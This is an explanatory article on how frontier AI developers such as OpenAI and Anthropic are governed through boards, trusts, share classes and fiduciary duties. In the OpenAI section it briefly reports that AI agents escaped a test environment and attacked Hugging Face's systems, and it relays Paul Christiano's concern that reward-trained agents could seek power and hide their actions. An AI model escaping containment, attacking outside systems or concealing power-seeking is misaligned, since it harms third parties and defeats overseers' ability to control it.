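# How AI Developers Are Governed Without State Regulation, and How Corruption and Loss of Trust Arise

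## Who directs an AI company, and what tools they have

Corporate governance is the system of powers, duties and procedures through which people direct a company and hold its managers to account. At frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, insiders still make most of the decisions about which models to train, how to test them and when to release them. A small number of people at OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and their competitors therefore make choices that may affect people who own no shares in these companies and have no contract with them. Boards, trusts, written safety policies, auditors, employees, insurers and agreements between companies can limit those choices without an order from a regulator. These arrangements can fail through corruption (the abuse of entrusted power for private gain) or because people rely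 on a company that does not deserve their trust.

### Shareholders, directors, managers and staff

A company is a legal person that can own property and sign contracts, but people have to act for it. Shareholders supply money in return for shares. They elect directors and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter, but they cannot give orders to managers. The directors together form the board, which holds the legal authority over the business. The board appoints a chief executive, who hires the other managers and runs the company day to day. Staff work under employment contracts and usually have no vote.

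A board can dismiss the chief executive, refuse a budget or an acquisition, set up committees and demand documents. But most directors of a large company have other jobs and meet only several times a year, so they mainly see what managers show them. A board also can't make engineers stay or investors keep funding the company. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

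Control rights are the legal powers to appoint, remove or overrule the people who run an organisation. In the simplest company, each share has one vote, and whoever holds more than half of the shares picks the board. A company can also separate votes from claims on profits by issuing several classes of share. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes five classes. Class A, the class on public sale, has one vote per share. Class N has the same claim on profits but almost no votes, and mostly belongs to business partners. Employees receive Class E, which carries votes only on limited matters. A single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no claim on profits. Class T also has no claim on profits, but it lets a trust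 elect a majority of the board.

Buyers of the public shares therefore own part of the business without controlling it. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote. Unequal voting rights are also common outside AI. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

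The table shows who can choose the directors at six developers. The first two are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against other people's interests and a stated public purpose.

| Developer | Legal form | Controlling party | Position as of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, which appoints and can remove every director | November 2026 |
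| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with listed shares | A trust elects four of seven directors; the co-founders' 50.1% of general votes decides the other three | November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation with listed shares | Alphabet, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes | 2025 |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation with listed shares | Mark Zuckerberg, founder and chief executive, who holds most of the votes | 2025 |
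| SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation | Elon Musk, through voting control of SpaceX | Early 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Privately held Chinese company | Liang Wenfeng, its founder, who also co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer | 2025 |

Four of the six companies are each controlled by one or two founders and have no separate body responsible for protecting a public purpose. A company can also change its legal form. xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and gave up that status after about a year, according to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a conference presentation in Hamburg.

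### The principal-agent problem

People who can choose a company's directors may still not get what they want from them, or from the managers under them. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. One party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act for it, but the agent knows more about what is going on and wants somewhat different things. For instance, a chief executive may prefer a bigger company to a more profitable one, and shareholders may not find out until the money is gone. The usual remedies all push managers towards shareholders' interests. They include paying managers partly in shares, having accountants check the accounts and letting shareholders vote directors out.

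That is only part of what a frontier developer needs. If a model helps someone build a weapon, most of the victims will have no stake in the company, while the shareholders collect the gains from releasing it early. Paying managers in shares may make this problem worse, because it gives them more reason to take risks that harm outsiders.

The facts are also unusually hard to get. An airline's shareholders can count its crashes, but finding out whether a model can deceive its testers takes technical expertise and access to evidence stored on the developer's own computers. Even directors depend on tests that the company's staff design and interpret. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker in an interview about OpenAI that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when so little has to be public.

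Close competition also rewards a company for rushing. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, allege that to launch ahead of a competitor, the company overrode its safety team's request for more time to test GPT-4o. Whether or not the allegation is true, any developer whose competitors are a few weeks behind would have the same incentive.

Investors can also influence an AI company by declining to fund it, whatever votes they hold. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in all. It had raised $65 billion privately in May. A company that needs this much money has to keep future investors willing to provide it.

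### Duties, and who can enforce them

The law generally addresses the principal-agent problem through fiduciary duty, which requires directors or trustees to act loyally and carefully for those they serve, or for a stated purpose. Loyalty means not putting their own interests first, and care means informing themselves before they decide. Courts rarely second-guess a decision made by honest, informed directors, even if it turns out badly. In an ordinary corporation, directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, so a director who wants to give up profit for public safety generally has to explain why this also serves the company in the long run.

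A public benefit corporation relaxes that constraint. Delaware corporate law governs both OpenAI's and Anthropic's companies. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation (its founding charter). The public benefit in Anthropic's certificate is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

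The same statute makes the duty hard to enforce. Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people affected, so a user or a neighbour of a data centre cannot sue over how directors balance these interests. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue. In a company listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion in October 2025, which makes 2% worth about $10 billion. Anthropic's shares now trade on Nasdaq, so about 24,100 shares at the offering price would be enough, which a campaign group with a rich donor could afford.

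It would probably lose, though, because a director satisfies the balancing duty with any decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Unless the charter says otherwise, a failure to strike the balance counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith if the director has no conflict of interest. Every two years the company must also give its shareholders a statement of its progress towards the public benefit, but it need not publish that statement unless its charter or bylaws require it. The form therefore mostly permits directors to put safety ahead of profit rather than requiring them to, and they will seldom be sued whichever they choose.

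Delaware directors also have a duty to monitor their company. The duty dates from a 1996 case about a company called Caremark, and in 2019 the state's supreme court applied it to Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019). The opinion gives the facts as a shareholder alleged them. Inspectors had found failings at Blue Bell's plants since 2009. In 2014 the company had ten positive tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, and managers knew about them. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular time to discuss it. Its 2014 minutes don't mention listeria, though they do say that an outside sanitation audit "went well". In 2015 contaminated ice cream killed three people.

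The court let the suit go ahead. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a board-level system for monitoring the company's central risks, and must then pay attention to the information it produces. A board that makes no such effort is disloyal, which the law treats as worse than being careless. Blue Bell's directors pointed to regular visits by government inspectors and to managers' safety manuals, but the court said neither was a system for informing the board.

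*The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* argues roughly that the boards of AI companies have the same obligation for model safety that the board in *Marchand* had for food safety. It cites a March 2026 case in which a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that harmed a teenage user, and reasons that once courts treat product design as a source of liability, boards must monitor it. That seems plausible for harms to users. It is less clear for a catastrophic risk that has not yet led to a verdict or a statutory violation, since the court in *Marchand* was concerned with compliance as well as safety, in an industry with many binding rules.

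The duty is also narrow. Lockwood (2019), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Director Oversight Obligation*, notes that such claims are difficult to plead and prove, and the *Marchand* ruling decided only that the allegations were sufficient for the case to proceed. Courts consider whether the board tried to build a monitoring system, not whether the system worked. Strine cites an earlier case in which a bank paid $50 million in fines and its directors still won because they had procedures in place. Directors of an AI developer who receive regular safety reports would very likely meet this duty, even if they read the reports and approved a reckless release. Because a shareholder brings such a suit on the company's behalf, any damages go to the company and not to the people who were hurt.

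### Deciding, restraining, checking and informing

The word "oversight" covers four jobs. Deciding means making a choice, and restraining means having the power to block or reverse someone else's choice. Checking means finding out whether the company's claims are true, and informing means getting facts and advice to the people who need them. Checking and informing do not by themselves give anyone the power to stop a decision.

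Suppose OpenAI finishes a model and finds in testing that it is good at planning cyberattacks. The staff who ran the tests inform the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, this group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes that decision, according to Stokel-Walker. The Safety and Security Committee, which sits on the nonprofit's side, can halt a release under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee also reviews safety processes, though an outside evaluator with access to the model could check them more independently.

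These roles differ in whether an objection can stop a decision. The chief executive can release the model over the advisory group's objection, but the committee can use its power to stop the release.

Lines of authority at Anthropic are less clear. Its trust can elect and remove most of the directors but has no direct power over any particular model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he found no explicit requirement in the prospectus for managers to defer to the board on questions such as whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. In practice, the trustees' influence over a release would depend on whether they learned of a problem in time and whether the directors they had chosen were willing to act.

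Blue Bell shows why the jobs depend on one another. Its directors had the authority to stop production, but according to the shareholder, nobody told them there was a reason to.

### Where the state comes in

All of this rests on law. Company law creates boards and shareholders' votes. Contracts can add powers, such as the safety committee's approval right, which comes from an agreement between OpenAI's nonprofit and its business. Charity law binds the directors of a nonprofit to its mission. But the law mostly lets private people decide whether to use these powers. No official tells the trustees whom to elect or the committee which model to hold back. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* even calls corporate law a form of AI law already, but concedes that a company's legal form gives people discretion without directing how they use it.

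The boundary is less clear where the state requires a company to have rules but lets the company write them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both the safety document that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires and a public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI still chooses much of the content, but it must now have a framework.

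Public officials also supervise charities. California's Attorney General has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts in the state, including out-of-state nonprofits with assets there, such as OpenAI's. By agreement, the Attorney General gets regular meetings with the company's leaders and at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the business's mission or control. The agreement includes no vote on releasing a model, but if the nonprofit's directors neglected its mission, a public official would be responsible for objecting. Delaware's statute makes no official responsible for enforcing a public benefit corporation's balancing duty and leaves that to shareholders.

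## A charity in control of a company: OpenAI

A nonprofit corporation has directors but no shareholders. Nobody can sell it or collect its profits, and its directors usually choose their own successors. Its assets must serve the purpose in its founding documents. It can own shares in a business, and if those shares carry enough votes, it controls the business. This arrangement is common in Denmark, where, for example, the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drugmaker Novo Nordisk.

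The advantage of putting a charity in control of a frontier developer is that the people who make the final decisions owe their loyalty to a purpose and not to investors. They can refuse a release that would earn a fortune but endanger the public. But a charity has no owners, who would have a financial reason to watch the directors and the votes to replace them. The beneficiaries can't do this instead. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and the state's Attorney General represents them.

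### From laboratory to capped-profit company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. It relied at first on donations, including $38 million from Musk, but these could not pay for the computing power needed for large models. So in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money.

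The subsidiary capped what investors could earn. In March 2019, OpenAI announced a cap of 100 times the investment for the first round. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that. The nonprofit also managed the subsidiary and reserved the right to govern any AGI. Investors could not vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

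In November 2023 that board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Sutskever, its chief scientist. The others were the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They said publicly that they had dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Brockman resigned that day. Microsoft, the largest investor, heard the news only minutes before the public did.

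Managers and investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. Talks broke down on Sunday night, and the board replaced its first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. On Monday, OpenAI's staff published a letter telling the board to reinstate both men and resign. The signers said they might otherwise move to Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

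Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, joined him.

The new board had the law firm WilmerHale investigate Altman's dismissal. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticised the old board for acting hastily, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Altman rejoined the board when the summary came out.

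The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but not the practical power to keep him out, because OpenAI's value lay largely in staff who could leave and in computing power that Microsoft supplied. If most of the staff had left, the charity would have kept full control of a company with little value. According to the staff letter, the directors had told managers that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". A charity can coherently take that position, though an ordinary company's board hardly could. But most of OpenAI's researchers would then have continued their work at Microsoft without a charity overseeing them, so it is hard to see how the mission would have benefited.

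Toner and McCauley regard the episode as a check that failed. They wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives. In an interview that month, Toner gave some of the examples missing from the board's statement. By her account, Altman had not told the board about the launch of ChatGPT beforehand or about his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given directors inaccurate information about safety processes. The staff who defended Altman had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

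Another view is that the check was sound but the directors used it badly. They might have prevailed with the same legal powers if they had published their reasons, talked to senior staff first and chosen a successor who did not want Altman back. Altman's supporters go further and think the reversal was justified. Nearly everyone who worked for him wanted him back, and they presumably knew him better than part-time directors did.

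The WilmerHale summary gives this last view only limited support, because conduct that does not *require* dismissal may still justify it. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. The memo is one colleague's allegation, but it makes it harder to believe that the board acted on a whim. The directors probably had serious grounds and handled the dismissal poorly. It is much less certain that better handling would have been enough for the dismissal to stand, given Microsoft's offer and the money involved.

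### The 2025 recapitalisation

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would keep some shares and run charitable programmes in health care, education and science. Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review, and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, was also examining the plan. Former employees, charities and Musk opposed it. In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control but still intended to abolish the profit caps. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes Altman as saying that the caps had suited a future with one dominant AGI project but not "a world of many great AGI companies".

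The recapitalisation closed on 28 October 2025 and exchanged the old claims on the company for ordinary shares. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers who had campaigned against the conversion.

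| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | Only a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints the company's directors and can block safety and security decisions |
| Mission against profit | Mission came first | At best, directors would balance the two | Only the mission counts on safety and security; directors balance the two elsewhere |
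| Nonprofit's financial claim | Reportedly about 2% of the equity, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26% of the equity, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No |

The campaigners call the outcome a substantial improvement on the proposal but still contrary to the charity's mission. They particularly regret the change in the last row. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI. When they did, the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI at all.

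It is hard to tell whether the charity got a fair price, because OpenAI has not published the full terms of the old caps. A 26% stake is worth far more than 2% if the company does moderately well. But the caps were meant for a future in which AGI made the company's owners extremely rich, and the profits above the caps could then have been worth more than a quarter of the company.

The warrant, a right to receive more shares later, makes up for some of this. It pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The 2025 deal valued OpenAI at about $500 billion, so if the number of shares stays the same, the company would have to be worth more than roughly $5 trillion. OpenAI has not said how many shares the Foundation would then get. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when it should be cautious.

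### Control over directors and releases

The Foundation controls the company through Class N stock, which is separate from its 26% stake. Only the holder of Class N stock can appoint the company's directors. According to the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, issue more Class N stock, or give any other class of stock a vote on directors. The Foundation gives up this control only if its own board decides to.

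Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell its whole stake and still choose the board. They belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organisations, and think buyers of OpenAI's shares should know about this risk. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public. The Foundation's ability to sell shares without losing control is mostly an advantage for the mission, since it can use the money for grants.

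The other shareholders' one way to push back is to remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted a 26% stake against a removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to favour it. That percentage falls as new share issues dilute the Foundation's stake, or if the Foundation sells shares. The Foundation would still choose the replacement for any director removed.

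The conditions also require the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues". This is much stricter than Delaware's statute, which requires directors to balance profit against other interests. The rule's scope is uncertain, because the memorandum applies it to everything the Safety and Security Committee decides but does not otherwise define the phrase. Advertising and lobbying probably fall outside it, even where they affect how safely AI develops.

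The committee belongs to the Foundation and can require safeguards or halt a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives everything its directors receive. The company must meet the committee's reasonable requests for staff and technology without charge, and the Foundation's board settles disagreements about what is reasonable. These terms address a weakness that the *Marchand* case exposed at Blue Bell, where directors had authority but no information.

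A board resolution of 15 September 2024 sets out the committee's powers, but OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain was written. The memorandum does not oblige the committee to publish its decisions either. This makes it difficult for outsiders to know what part, if any, the committee played when OpenAI paused training and shelved a model in 2026. Not For Private Gain also expresses doubt that part-time directors can supervise thousands of employees without a staff of their own.

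A decision to halt a release might survive the kind of revolt that brought Altman back, because staff are less likely to resign over a delayed product than over the loss of a leader most of them support. The company has also agreed in a contract to the committee's power to halt releases, and two attorneys general know about it. But the Foundation still depends on the same employees and investors as before. If it tried to dismiss a popular chief executive again, nothing in the 2025 conditions would keep the staff from leaving.

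### Two boards with nearly the same members

The structure's main weakness is that the same people hold most of the seats on both boards. When the recapitalisation closed, all of the Foundation's eight directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. By the first anniversary, nine of eleven did. The Foundation's board appoints and supervises the company's directors, but most of its members would have to find themselves at fault to remove the company's board for neglecting the mission.

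Their duties also differ between the two meetings. As Foundation directors they owe loyalty to the mission and the public. As company directors they must also weigh shareholders' returns, except on safety and security. If the company wanted to spend heavily on lobbying against a safety law, a director could properly support that at the company for commercial reasons, and then have to consider, as a Foundation director, whether it justified replacing the company's directors. The memorandum's remedy is annual training on these duties by outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer.

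The lawyer Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal could count as an attempt, but he was back within five days. OpenAI did not reply when the news site CalMatters asked what safeguards would keep the Foundation independent, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

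OpenAI says the overlap is deliberate and that shared directors keep the mission and commercial success advancing together and avoid "fragmented governance". The argument has some merit. A separate board might know little about the business and learn of problems late, and the directors who dismissed Altman misjudged how staff and investors would react. But the Foundation could get information about the business without sharing directors. Kolter already receives all the company board's papers as an observer, and the other Foundation directors could have the same right.

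The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), published by a group of critics a year after the deal, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. The finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined as directors in July 2026, sit on both boards. The critics also question the independence of directors with other business ties to OpenAI. D'Angelo held equity in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, and Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. The memorandum requires a majority of independent directors on the company's board but lets that board decide who counts as independent.

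The critics' case on safety is more mixed. They say that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams over about two years, and they point to an incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both bear on whether the Foundation's supervision works. But the critics are wrong to say that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource its safety committee properly. It gives the Foundation a right to reasonable support from the company, and leaves it to the Foundation to exercise that right.

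They also complain that OpenAI dropped safety from its mission statement. The change matters as a signal, but the legal duty depends on the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the memorandum left unchanged. The Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI.

The two states gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who did not sit on the company's board. It met the deadline about seven weeks early, when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had once worked at OpenAI, joined on 9 September 2026. California's version of the condition refers to a "current" director, and OpenAI's website had said that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. Both phrases suggest that an existing director would leave the company's board. The Foundation instead appointed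 someone new, so the number of people who sit on both boards did not fall. The critics still accept that the appointment satisfied the requirement, and it clearly satisfies Delaware's wording.

Christiano also joined the Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, though he stresses that these estimates are subjective. He thinks AI may soon automate AI research, so that each improvement speeds up the next. Developers also train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He does not believe the industry, including OpenAI, is on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

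He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". A developer can slow down, improve its safeguards and share evidence about danger without waiting for its competitors. He says that he is neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". To meet that standard, the committee he sits on would have to disclose much more than the conditions require.

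Christiano brings expertise that the board needed and has no duty to the company's shareholders, but he is only one of eleven directors. He and Kolter can argue in the committee for halting a model, but they can't replace the company's directors without the votes of people who sit on both boards.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity he had funded into a business to enrich themselves. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury took about two hours to reject his claims. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, Fortune (2026) reported.

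The jurors decided only that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. They did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped those leaders, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business should count against him. The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No ruling on an appeal had emerged by early December 2026.

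OpenAI therefore won the case without a judgment that its change of structure was lawful. The attorneys general agreed not to object, but their decision is not a court's finding. The California Attorney General expressly relied on OpenAI's information being accurate and complete, and reserved all rights. Bracy and Aguilar report that the office has since confirmed it is investigating OpenAI. If the Foundation breaks the memorandum, the state can take it to the Superior Court in San Francisco. A user, or a former donor who sues too late, has no comparable way to enforce the mission.

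### The Foundation's assets and grants

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with about $167 billion in assets, which made it the largest charity in the United States. These figures come from a tax filing that *The New York Times* obtained, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion of that was equity in the company, and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares.

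The Foundation has given away very little of this so far. It made $7.6 million in grants in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025, when it supported more than 200 organisations. But over the eight months to early December 2026, it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). It has promised $25 billion in all for curing diseases and for technical work on making society resilient to AI, but gave no timetable when it announced the sum.

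US tax law generally requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on assets of $167 billion. It also restricts how much of a business a private foundation can own. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the Foundation avoids these rules because it still qualifies as a public charity. The Foundation has fair reasons to start slowly, since it had few staff and its wealth consists of shares that it can't easily sell before a public offering.

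Those shares also create a conflict of interest that separate boards would not remove. If the safety committee halted an important model and OpenAI's share price fell by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion at the 2025 valuation, far more than it has ever given away. The Foundation's grants for AI resilience create a similar conflict, because research that exposes dangers in OpenAI's models could reduce the value of the shares that fund it.

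## A trust that elects directors: Anthropic

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors. The trustees and directors are separate groups, whereas most directors of the OpenAI Foundation also sit on the board of the company it controls.

When Anthropic explained the trust in 2023, it said that customers, workers and suppliers can at least bargain with the company, but the general public can't. It expected AI to affect the public on an unprecedented scale, with effects ranging from better medicine to economic disruption and "fundamental threats to humanity". Its directors could already weigh those effects because the company was a public benefit corporation, and Anthropic intended the trust to give them a reason to do so.

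### A shareholder with no financial stake

In a trust, trustees hold property and must use it for somebody else's benefit. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law and has the same purpose as the company. Its main property is one Class T share. The share pays no dividends and would earn nothing if another company bought Anthropic, so the trustees can't get richer by rushing a release.

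The share's power grew in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. It now elects four of seven. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) dates that right to February 2026 and adds that one of the four seats carries an additional approval requirement. If the trustees need another party's consent for that seat, they can freely fill only three seats, one short of a majority.

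Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. The trustees now choose new trustees by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. They must give the board's nominating and governance committee advance notice of an appointment. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent, but it exempts a "controlled company", and the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic one, so Amodei can serve. The committee has no stated veto over new trustees, but the notice gives the founders a chance to object.

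The trust also receives advance notice of certain company decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, gives two examples: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Notice gives the trustees time to persuade the directors they elected, or to replace them, and those directors can then vote the decision down. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that the trust can block important decisions, which is true only in this indirect sense.

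Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the trustees can't veto a model release. They also can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. When Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, was joining the trust, it said the trustees advise the board and senior managers on critical decisions. Managers can ignore the advice, but that is risky because the trustees pick most of the directors, who can dismiss managers.

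A trust without beneficiaries needs someone else who can sue if the trustees neglect their duty. Under the trust agreement, the company and groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough can sue. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a critic's post on the forum LessWrong, describes a worry that this was a loophole for investors. An independent person then told the critic that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules. That is probably right, but trustees can also be too timid, and the company and its shareholders would seldom have a reason to sue them for that. At OpenAI, two attorneys general can at least object on the public's behalf.

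### The five classes of share

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, the general vote fills three of the board's seats, and the trust has the right to fill the other four.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
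| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company that seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes, the same as Class A |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors; no general vote | No |

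According to Zinner, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4% after the November offering, and all seven companies that bought shares in the accompanying private sale also received Class N shares. These shares generally convert to Class A if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic has also put about 5% of the company, in Class N shares, into its Public Benefit Fund, which can donate to nonprofits or support the mission in other ways.

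The seven co-founders who control the Class F share are Dario Amodei (the chief executive), Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann, whom the company still calls a co-founder, has no say over the share. The seven can name successors in a confidential ranked list, so public shareholders may not know who is next in line.

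If a majority of these founders can't agree on how to vote, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the Class A holders decide. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. The Class T share does not expire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, therefore expects the founders to run Anthropic for a long time and the trust to run it once enough of them have left.

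Selling new shares normally weakens existing owners' control. Suppose someone holds 5.01 billion of a company's 10 billion shares, or 50.1%. If the company sells another billion shares to the public, that holding falls to about 45.5% of the 11 billion total, and the owner loses the majority.

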